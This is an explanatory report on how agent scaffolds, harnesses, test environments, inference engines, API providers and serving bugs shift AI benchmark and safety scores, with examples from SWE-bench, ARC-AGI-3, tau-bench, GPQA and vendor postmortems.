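An agent may call the model hundreds of times for a single task, while a question-and-answer test usually needs one call per question. Between calls, the scaffold carries out the action specified in the model's output, checks whether the run should end and builds the next prompt. A flaw in any of these steps can recur at every turn.

### The steps of a run

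Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a software project. The scaffold sends the model the bug report, standing instructions and a list of tools for searching files, editing them and running commands. The model replies with a tool call, structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. The scaffold parses the call, runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. When the model submits its work or reaches a limit, the benchmark's software runs tests on the changed code and counts the task as solved if they pass.

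The choice of tools can raise or lower an agent's score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collected reports of scaffold changes in which the model stayed the same. When the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to two, the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. A search assistant called WarpGrep raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. Both results come from companies testing their own products.

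Scaffolds also differ in how they parse tool calls. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined the four scaffolds that come with tau-bench, a test in which an agent deals with simulated customers. In the "tool-calling" scaffold, a syntax error in a tool call ends the run, and if the model calls several tools at once, only the first call runs. In the ReAct scaffold, where the model alternates between written reasoning and actions, the run continues after the same syntax error. A model prone to such errors would fail tasks under the tool-calling scaffold that it might solve under ReAct.

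A scaffold's error handling can completely hide differences between models. In ComtradeBench, an earlier benchmark by Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, an agent downloads trade records from a deliberately unreliable service, cleans them and submits the result. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records. With this scaffold, seven models submitted byte-identical, correct results on one task. When the models had to do this work themselves, four still got everything right, GPT-4o scored 0.4 out of 1, and two scored zero.

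In a longer test on that task, GPT-4o began all 30 runs by requesting page 0 from a service that numbers its pages from 1. It tried another page number in 14 runs and solved the task each time. In the other 16, it repeated the same request and failed. The service's error message contributed to these failures because it included a flag that suggested retrying.

Long runs also need context compression. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so the scaffold has to drop or summarise older material when the conversation gets too long. If this removes the message in which the agent found the faulty file, the agent has to find it again.

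Every scaffold has a stopping rule. In Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the limit is two million tokens of new text or 20 million of text re-read from a cache, after which the model must submit whatever it has. A tight limit can make a task impossible. One ComtradeBench task required the model to write out 750 records at about 54 tokens each, or roughly 40,000 tokens, but the limit was 6,000 or 12,000 depending on the model. No model could have submitted more than about 30% of the records, and the researchers excluded the task.

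Limits on cost and turns may also explain part of a large change in GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Pro. At the benchmark's launch in September 2025, Scale AI reported 23.3% for GPT-5 with the SWE-Agent scaffold. Scale AI's later *SWE-Bench Pro* results page gives 36.3% with the same model and scaffold, no cap on cost and a limit of 250 turns. The later run used high reasoning effort, which could also have raised the score.

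### Measured differences on coding benchmarks

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro under Scale's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. With 731 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two figures don't come from one controlled experiment, and the runs may have differed in their limits as well as their scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues took both figures from a leaderboard kept by Morph, the company that makes WarpGrep, and Quesma (2026) lists the 55.4% as self-reported.

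OpenAI later judged about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks broken. If no agent can pass those tasks, the 9.5-point gap corresponds to about 13.6 points on the other 70%. But if some scaffolds make it easier to pass faulty tests, part of the gap is unrelated to fixing bugs.

The table shows other comparisons. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* tests whether agents can answer questions about a codebase. Codex is OpenAI's coding product. SWE-bench Verified has 500 Python bug-fixing tasks, and the Mini version uses 50 of them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues collected all the scores except those for SWE Atlas.

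| Benchmark | Model | First scaffold | Second scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HAL Generalist: 34% | SWE-Agent: 68% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 (medium effort) | HAL Generalist: 12% | SWE-Agent: 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | SWE-agent: 58.6% | xAI's own: 72–75% |
| SWE Atlas | GPT-5.4 | mini-SWE-agent: 36.3 | Codex: 40.8 |
| SWE Atlas | Claude Opus 4.6 | mini-SWE-agent: 30.0 | Claude Code: 33.3 |

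The 34-point gaps are between a general-purpose scaffold and one built for coding, on only 50 tasks. Scores on a test that small are quite noisy. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page, two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 with SWE-Agent averaged 61%, with one run 7 points higher and the other 7 points lower. The smaller SWE Atlas gaps are probably closer to the difference between two competent coding scaffolds. On the full SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found differences between scaffolds of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

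Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model. They note that the six leading models on SWE-bench Pro were only 4.9 points apart under the standard scaffold, about half of Opus 4.5's gain in Claude Code. This comparison favours their argument, since models at the top of a leaderboard are bound to have similar scores. Scores ranged from 8.2 to 36.3 across all the models that Scale ran with mini-SWE-agent on SWE Atlas. The scaffold can easily determine the order of models with similar scores, but it rarely makes a weak model score as well as a leading one.

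### Faults in the test environment

An agent also needs an environment to act in, such as a virtual machine, a copy of a code project or a simulated customer. These environments are hard to maintain. OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini. An agent that solved 334 of those 477 tasks (70%) would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500, depending on how it did on the other 23.

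The effect is usually smaller than these bounds allow. Epoch AI runs 484 of the tasks and calculated that leaving out the other 16 would change one published score for GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8%. Omitted tasks matter more if they are unusually hard, or if two developers omit different ones and then compare scores.

A faulty environment can also make a task too easy. Agents with web access sometimes find the benchmark's answers online, so evaluators have to keep updating a list of blocked sites. In the retail part of tau-bench, an agent that does nothing passes five of the 115 test tasks, because the correct outcome for those tasks is an unchanged database. Tau-bench uses a language model to simulate the customer, and Epoch AI notes that the choice of this model can noticeably affect the score.

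### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, published two top scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for the same model on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize calls its scaffolds harnesses.

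The Standard harness is the same for every provider. It gives the model all the information needed to solve each game, but between actions the model keeps only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue from earlier work.

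OpenAI had described the problem two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In the official harness, its model GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so removing it puts them at a disadvantage that a model trained differently might not share.

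ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and its results show that the effect of the harness depends heavily on this setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

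The two headline scores come from different levels of effort, so the 37-point difference between them doesn't exactly measure the harness's effect at either level. The choice of harness would also change a researcher's conclusions about reasoning effort. Going from no reasoning to the maximum added 27.5 points under Standard but only 1.9 under the Provider Adapter, where nearly every score was already close to 100%.

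Many reports, including the technology news site TNW's launch coverage, then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's later article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Under that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. The other 37 points of the apparent gain came from giving the newer model a different harness, a clear case of a differential deviation.

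### Separating scaffold effects from noise

The ARC-AGI-3 difference is too large to be random variation. Smaller gaps are harder to judge because agents often succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models with each of tau-bench's four scaffolds on the same 15 retail tasks, once per task. The average scores were:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
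|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's score varied by up to 0.267, or four tasks, between scaffolds. It tied with Sonnet under the Act scaffold but came last under ReAct. When the researchers repeated Sonnet's tool-calling run with identical settings, its score rose by 0.133, from 0.733 to 0.867. They did not rerun GPT-4o, whose results might vary more or less than Sonnet's.

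GPT-4o's best and worst scaffolds gave different results on eight tasks, and the best scaffold did better on six of them. If each of the eight were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen 29% of the time. Stronger evidence is that ReAct did worst for all three models, even though it tolerates the syntax errors that end a run under tool-calling. By a standard calculation, about 60 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference like GPT-4o's, so the full set of 115 retail tasks would probably have been enough.

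### Inter-scaffold reliability

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) introduced inter-scaffold reliability, a measure of how well rankings of models hold when the scaffold changes. The name is based on an analogy with the agreement between two examiners who mark the same students.

They start by dividing the variation in results into parts. *V*<sub>M</sub> is the variance due to lasting differences between models, and *V*<sub>MT</sub> reflects the fact that different models do well on different tasks. *V*<sub>MS</sub> reflects the fact that different models do well with different scaffolds. *V*<sub>E</sub> is the remaining variation in single results. For two scaffolds tested on the same *n* tasks, the reliability is

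*R* = (*V*<sub>M</sub> + *V*<sub>MT</sub>/*n*) / (*V*<sub>M</sub> + *V*<sub>MT</sub>/*n* + *V*<sub>MS</sub> + *V*<sub>E</sub>/*n*).

When *R* is near 1, the models would rank in nearly the same order under both scaffolds. When it is near 0, their order under one scaffold is of little use for predicting their order under the other. The formula leaves out a scaffold's average quality because a benefit shared equally by all models does not change their order.

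In an invented example, *V*<sub>M</sub> is 1.0, *V*<sub>MT</sub> is 0.5, *V*<sub>MS</sub> is 0.5 and *V*<sub>E</sub> is 3.29, which the statistical model fixes. With 50 tasks, *R* is 1.01/1.58, or 0.64. With 500 tasks, it is 0.66. The extra tasks barely raise *R* because *V*<sub>MS</sub> is not divided by *n*. If *V*<sub>MS</sub> were 0.1 instead of 0.5, 50 tasks would give an *R* of 0.86.

Hardy and colleagues applied this to 29,923 agent runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks. Their estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The estimates are imprecise because the leaderboard has only two or three scaffolds per benchmark. The 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. The data suggest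 that some benchmarks are much more sensitive than others, but they don't support a precise ranking of all nine.

The same results ranked particular combinations of model and scaffold far more reliably than they ranked models alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for the combinations and between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models. Even adding infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.10. A leaderboard can therefore be a reliable guide to which complete system did best but a poor guide to which model is best.

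### Scaffold effects on safety scores

Safety benchmarks usually test a model with a single direct request, but companies often deploy it inside a scaffold. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether the scores carry over. He ran six models: Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds:

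- **ReAct:** The model could reason and use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad for up to five rounds. It used a tool in only about a quarter of the logged runs.
- **Multi-agent:** The model wrote an answer, a second copy of it criticised the answer for safety and accuracy, and the first could then revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** The model split the question into parts, separate calls answered each part, and a final call combined the results.

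The test had 2,617 items. BBQ (800 items) tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA (817) tests for common misconceptions. A sycophancy test (500) measures whether the model agrees with an opinion because the user holds it. The other 500 items, from XSTest and OR-Bench, test whether the model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Six models, each run in four configurations, produced 62,808 records, of which Gringras analysed 60,112 after exclusions.

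Across all benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers counted as safe. The figure was 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with multi-agent and 68.6% with map-reduce. The drop with map-reduce was 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). The two smaller drops were statistically significant, but both were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter.

These averages combine gains and losses. Map-reduce lowered the TruthfulQA score from 83.5% to 64.2% and did worse on BBQ, but it improved the scores on XSTest and OR-Bench. It made almost no difference on sycophancy on average, but Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower and Llama 4 18.8 points higher. The multi-agent scaffold raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points and sycophancy resistance by 2.1.

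The main reason seems to be that map-reduce changes the question. TruthfulQA, BBQ and the sycophancy test are multiple-choice, but the calls that answered the separate parts almost never included the answer options. In a sample of 150 items, half had options when the model began splitting them up. None of the first calls to answer a part contained options, and very few of the later ones did. The final call included the options again, but the model had to choose among them using answers written without them. XSTest and OR-Bench ask for free-text replies, so splitting them up could not remove any options.

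Gringras tested this explanation by putting the options back into every call, using 200 items from TruthfulQA and BBQ. DeepSeek answered 162 correctly when asked directly, 101 through map-reduce, and 141 through map-reduce with the options restored. Opus recovered about 91% of its loss, Mistral 63% and GPT-5.2 40%, but Llama recovered none. The missing options therefore explain much, but not all, of the loss in most of the models. Longer reasoning is unlikely to explain the rest, because scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points when Gringras asked models to reason step by step without splitting up the question.

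Answering without multiple-choice options is not harmful in itself. In a separate experiment with 220 items, five models scored 4.8 points better on BBQ and 19.6 points better on sycophancy when they answered in their own words. A language model graded those answers, while a fixed rule scored the multiple-choice ones, so some of the improvement may come from the grading. Still, the result suggests that the problem with map-reduce comes from mixing the two formats.

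The instructions inside a scaffold also affect scores. Some BBQ questions can be answered from the accompanying passage, while for others the correct answer is "cannot be determined". A critic looking for bias tends to push the model towards that answer. The multi-agent scaffold raised accuracy on the ambiguous questions from 96.8% to 98.6% but lowered it on the answerable ones from 84.9% to 67.9%. When Gringras kept the number of calls constant and made the review for bias more aggressive, BBQ accuracy fell in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. An aggressive review for misconceptions improved TruthfulQA scores.

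Gringras also found that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results and the scaffold only 0.5%. Scaffolds can still matter for safety, because the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty and opposite scaffold effects cancel out in an average. A company that uses map-reduce needs to know how it affects its own model on its own task.

Gringras reports that the study had fidelity problems of its own. His plan allowed 2,048 output tokens for the scaffolds and 1,024 for direct requests, but a configuration error limited every arm to 1,024, so only the scaffolds had less room than planned. Gemini appears to have been affected most, and without it the ReAct effect shrinks from −0.8 to −0.4 points and is no longer significant. With ReAct, the share of Gemini's multiple-choice answers that were unreadable rose from 1.0% to 3.4%. ReAct lowered Gemini's score by 1.6 points if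 these answers count as wrong but raised it by 0.6 if they are left out, which shows that dropping failed runs can reverse the sign of a result.

Because of a provider fault, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the sycophancy questions intended for Gemini 3 Pro, so Gringras removed those records. He also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, which might have favoured that model. Without Opus, the drop under map-reduce was 5.6 points instead of 7.3, so the main finding does not depend on Opus.

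### A common scaffold or each model's best

Evaluators disagree about which scaffold to use. Many prefer to run every model in the same one. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), does this with a command-line scaffold called Terminus-2 to make the comparison fair. If scaffolds differ, a developer may tune the one for its own model more carefully than the one for a competitor's. Epoch AI also warns that customising scaffolds for each model risks tuning them to the test.

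OpenAI takes the other side and recommends evaluations that use the same settings as its products. It benefits from higher scores for its own models, but the concern is real. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page reports that Opus 4.5 did drastically better in a scaffold based on Claude Code than in the leaderboard's own. After correcting a few grading errors by hand, the organisers declared the benchmark solved. Anyone relying on the original scaffold would have concluded that the model was still far from solving it.

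A shared scaffold affects some models more than others. For example, a harness that discards reasoning puts a model trained to keep it at a disadvantage. With the best-scaffold approach, nobody can tell how much of a developer's lead comes from the model and how much from the engineering around it. The choice between the two approaches should depend on the claim the evaluator wants to make.

The best evidence that one model is better than another in general is a comparison in several common scaffolds. A comparison in one scaffold shows only which model does better in that scaffold. A company choosing between Claude Code and Codex, however, needs to test the complete products, because the scaffolds are part of what it is choosing between. If it plans to put a model into its own software, it should test the model there.

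Evaluators should use the strongest scaffold available to test claims about the limits of a model's capability. A high score in any legitimate scaffold shows that the system can do the task, but a low score in a generic one may only mean that the scaffold suits the model poorly. This matters most when a developer argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous, since people who want to misuse it can build a better scaffold. For claims that a deployed system behaves safely, Gringras's results suggest that evaluators should test the exact configuration users will get, which may not include the strongest scaffold.

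Readers can apply these distinctions only if they know which scaffold produced each score. ARC Prize now labels the harness on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. A heading such as "standardized" does not identify the scaffold. Morph reports that the top three public results on Scale's standardized SWE-bench Pro leaderboard now come from mini-SWE-agent, whereas Scale ran its original tests with SWE-Agent.

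## Providers, API settings and serving faults

Harnesses and scaffolds send requests to an endpoint. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so it may have dozens of endpoints. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 23 providers of DeepSeek-V3/R1 at the end of 2025. Listed prices stayed fairly close together, but speed, context length, request formats and error handling differed much more. The researchers' company has a commercial interest in these differences because its AI Ping service routes requests between providers, but other groups have found similar ones.

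### From request to reply

Suppose an evaluator requests a model by name, with high reasoning effort and a limit of 64,000 output tokens. The request may go to an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which forwards it to one of several providers. The aggregator can drop a setting or pass it on in a form that the provider's software doesn't recognise. The provider's software may reject a setting it doesn't support, ignore it, or cut the token limit to 32,000 without an error message.

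The provider applies its copy of the chat template, which may be out of date, and an inference engine (the program that runs the model) then computes the reply. Some providers quantise the weights, storing each number with fewer bits to save memory, which changes the model slightly. The type of chip and how the provider splits the model across chips also affect the arithmetic. Two evaluators can therefore send identical requests at the same moment and get replies from quite different systems.

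### The same weights in different engines

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured the effect of the engine alone. They ran the same weights on the same type of GPU, applied the chat template themselves, and used greedy decoding with one request at a time. They compared five popular engines with Hugging Face's transformers library, which served as the reference. Some of their GSM8K scores, in percent, were:

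| Model | transformers | llama.cpp | LMDeploy | SGLang | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.83 | 90.45 | 90.45 | 90.45 | 90.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.23 | 84.15 | 84.53 | 84.23 | 74.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 78.47 | 78.24 | 73.54 | 78.24 | 61.87 |

Most of the large gaps came from two of Ollama's defaults. It added a start-of-text token to prompts the researchers had already formatted, and it applied a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse earlier tokens. Removing the extra token raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.35 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.67. For Llama, the extra token had a larger effect than the penalty. Neither default had much effect on Qwen3 4B, whose template has no start token. LMDeploy also added a start token to the DeepSeek model's prompts, and removing it raised the model's LMDeploy score by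 4.70 points, nearly the whole gap between LMDeploy and the reference library.

An evaluator who ran both Qwen3 4B and Llama in Ollama would report a gap of 16.5 points between them, compared with 6.6 in the reference library. Although both models run in the same engine, their scores deviate from the reference by different amounts.

Even with prompts and default settings aligned, differences in how the engines did the arithmetic changed some scores, in no consistent direction. Switching engines rarely changed the models' ranking. In the one reversal Pape and colleagues found, Qwen3 4B answered five more GPQA-Diamond questions correctly than the DeepSeek model in the reference library, but one fewer in LMDeploy. The choice of engine also changed the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreak prompts by 8.9 points, which matters to anyone relying on a safety test run in a different engine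 from the deployed one. Readers often can't tell which engine a study used. Of 2,257 conference papers that ran open models locally and released no code, only 36% named it.

An engine can also reject requests without running the model. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) tested whether small models could produce valid tool calls. Ollama rejected every request that included a list of tools for Phi-3 or Gemma-3, because the models' templates flagged them as not supporting tools. After its retries failed, the harness wrote a generic error message into the transcript as if the model had written it. Anyone counting valid tool calls in the transcripts would have scored both models at 0%.

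When the researchers described the tools in the prompt text instead, Gemma-3-4B made a valid call in every turn it produced. Phi-3's rate was 38%, but with only eight episodes the 95% interval was 12% to 75%. The llama.cpp engine ran the same weights without rejecting the request. With default settings, vLLM rejected the request for both models the researchers tested on it, and SGLang accepted it but returned the tool call as ordinary text.

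Comparing the models with tools supplied only in the prompt would also have been unfair. Llama-3.2 has built-in support for tool calls, and its rate of valid calls was 44% when it received the tools through the prompt alone, compared with 82% when it received them through both the prompt and the normal channel.

### Epoch AI's provider experiment

Epoch AI tested commercial providers by running five models on GPQA-Diamond and changing only the provider. The models were GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B-A22B Instruct, Kimi K2 Thinking, Kimi K2 Instruct and gpt-oss-120B, the last at three levels of reasoning effort. Epoch AI averaged four runs for each combination. Scores varied by provider for all five models, but more for some than for others. With four runs of 198 questions, the standard error of a score near 75% is at most about 1.5 points, so small gaps between providers could be due to chance.

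In its provider experiment, Epoch AI retried a failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong. This made sense for the experiment because a customer whose request keeps failing gets no answer, but it means that a low score may reflect an unreliable service rather than wrong answers from the model. Epoch's normal policy, which it follows for its benchmarking hub, is to report a score only once no errors remain, except in pathological cases.

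The faults included:

- Several providers returned rate-limit errors, especially for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter. Since these counted as wrong answers, they substantially lowered the scores.
- Some replies came back empty or broke off before reaching the token limit.
- SiliconFlow, Friendli and Cerebras had lower token limits than they advertised, and cut replies short even when the request set a higher limit.
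- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss from OpenRouter, so performance was the same at all three levels.
- A few requests ran past the ten-minute timeout, and occasionally a model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

Epoch dropped providers whose token limits were too low for a model to finish. For gpt-oss-120B, which needs more than 32,000 tokens on this test, it dropped Novita, among others.

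Rate-limit errors depend partly on how fast the evaluator sends requests, so slowing down may fix them. Truncation does more damage to models that write long chains of thought, and probably to their answers on the hardest questions. Losing the reasoning-effort setting produces no error, so a researcher studying reasoning effort through that route would have found that changing the setting made no difference and might have published this as a fact about gpt-oss.

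The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already found differences between hosts of gpt-oss-120B. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports that scores varied most on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, for which the firm averaged 32 runs per host.

### An API format that drops reasoning

Most providers accept requests in the format of OpenAI's Chat Completions API, so evaluators can use the same client code for many models. But the standard format has no field for returning a model's earlier reasoning to it, so in an agent test the model may have to choose each action without seeing its reasoning for the previous ones.

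MiniMax (2025) reported that its M2 model scored 87 on tau²-bench, the successor to tau-bench, when it kept its earlier reasoning, and 64 when it did not. Epoch AI describes this gap as the difference between MiniMax's own API and standard Chat Completions. The format causes the gap only indirectly, because MiniMax's OpenAI-compatible API has an extra field that carries the reasoning. Evaluators have to send that field back with each request, and client code written for other models may not do so.

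The effect was 12.6 points on BrowseComp, a web research test, but only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. These are the company's own figures, published while it was recommending its own API, so an independent test would be useful. The mechanism is plausible, though, because OpenAI found the same problem when ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action.

### Anthropic's three bugs

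Developers can also make mistakes when they serve their own models. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic explained how bugs had worsened Claude's replies to some users in August and early September 2025. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip and offers them through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The bugs affected these services differently.

The first bug sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming context window of one million tokens. It began on 5 August and initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the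 same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out to its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September and to Bedrock by 18 September.

The second bug was a configuration error on servers that used Google's TPU chips. From 25 August, it occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the reply, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. Customers on Bedrock and Vertex AI were not affected. Anthropic did not report what share of traffic this bug or the next one affected.

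The third bug came from an attempt to fix an older problem. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. They later found that some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens as most probable. In late August 2025, the engineers fixed this mismatch in precision and removed the workaround.

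But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the bug. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the problem there, and switched to an exact method.

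Ordinary evaluations could miss the first bug because its effect on the average score could be small. If a misrouted request had a 60% chance of a correct answer instead of 80%, the average would fall by 0.16 points with 0.8% of requests affected, and by 3.2 points with 16% affected. The standard error on a 500-question test is about 1.8 points. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and noted that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The symptoms differed between platforms, and the third bug could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

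A fault in 0.8% of requests can affect a much larger share of agent runs. If an agent makes 100 calls and each has an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, 55% of runs will contain at least one affected call. Because Anthropic's routing kept conversations on the same server, the bug probably affected fewer runs than this, but more calls within each affected run.

### Later investigations

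Six weeks after Anthropic's report, OpenAI published the results of a similar search in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025). It found no single large cause for complaints about its coding product. Some older hardware performed slightly worse in tests, so OpenAI removed it. A bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens a model may produce, made some replies switch language mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The API had also begun adding two extra line breaks around the list of tools, but the engineers concluded that this had no effect on performance.

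In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), Anthropic traced a new set of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The API was unaffected. Claude Code's default reasoning effort was medium instead of high from 4 March to 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to keep replies short hurt coding quality. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem with this instruction, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

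The effect on a study would depend on how the researchers accessed the model. Those who tested Opus 4.6 through the API avoided all three changes, while those who used Claude Code in March with the default effort setting tested the model at medium effort. The deletion bug was less likely to affect automated benchmarks, since they seldom leave a session idle for an hour.

Heavy load may also cause faults. The news item *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* describes user reports of garbled and repeated text from the company's GLM-5 models during complex coding-agent tasks, and links these faults to heavy traffic.

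### Why temperature zero can give different replies

At temperature zero, the same prompt should give the same reply every time. But the calculated probabilities can differ slightly between runs, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 to show that the order of addition can change the result in BF16, a common 16-bit format. The next number above 1 in BF16 is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1.0 first, the result rounds back to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 leaves it there.

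The order of addition can depend on other customers' requests. Providers process several requests together in a batch, and the engine may divide up the arithmetic differently when the batch size changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises research in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that this is often the main cause of varying replies. The calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but users cannot control which batch a request joins. Fixing the random seed does not help because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens.

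These tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the two replies continued from different words. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A long chain of thought has more tokens, so it is more likely to include a near-tie.

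Yuan and colleagues measured how much scores vary by running four models with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 9.15 points, or nearly three of the 30 problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, it was 1.04 points. The AIME figure is so large mainly because the test is so short. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero on AIME and 0.12 points on MATH500.

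In the more recent experiments by Pape and colleagues, many configurations gave exactly the same score in all 12 repetitions. For Qwen3 Thinking 30B on GPQA-Diamond, SGLang scored 72.73% every time, while vLLM averaged 69.28% with a spread of ±2.56 points. These runs used one request at a time, so they don't show the effect of other customers' traffic.

Variation can be larger on a commercial service. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, used OpenRouter to classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos. They repeated each classification 100 times at temperature zero, with eight models and 33 providers. Between 26% and 92% of sentences received the same label every time, depending on the model. For five of the eight models, most of the variance arose within individual providers, so choosing one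 provider would not have eliminated it. The results were perfectly reproducible on the researchers' own hardware.

Averaging scores over repeated runs reduces the effect of random variation. Yuan and colleagues recommend using a nonzero temperature, running the test several times, and reporting error bars and reply lengths with the average score. For a single run at temperature zero, they recommend 32-bit arithmetic. Averaging cannot correct a difference present in every run, such as Ollama's repetition penalty.

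### When the newest model looks worse

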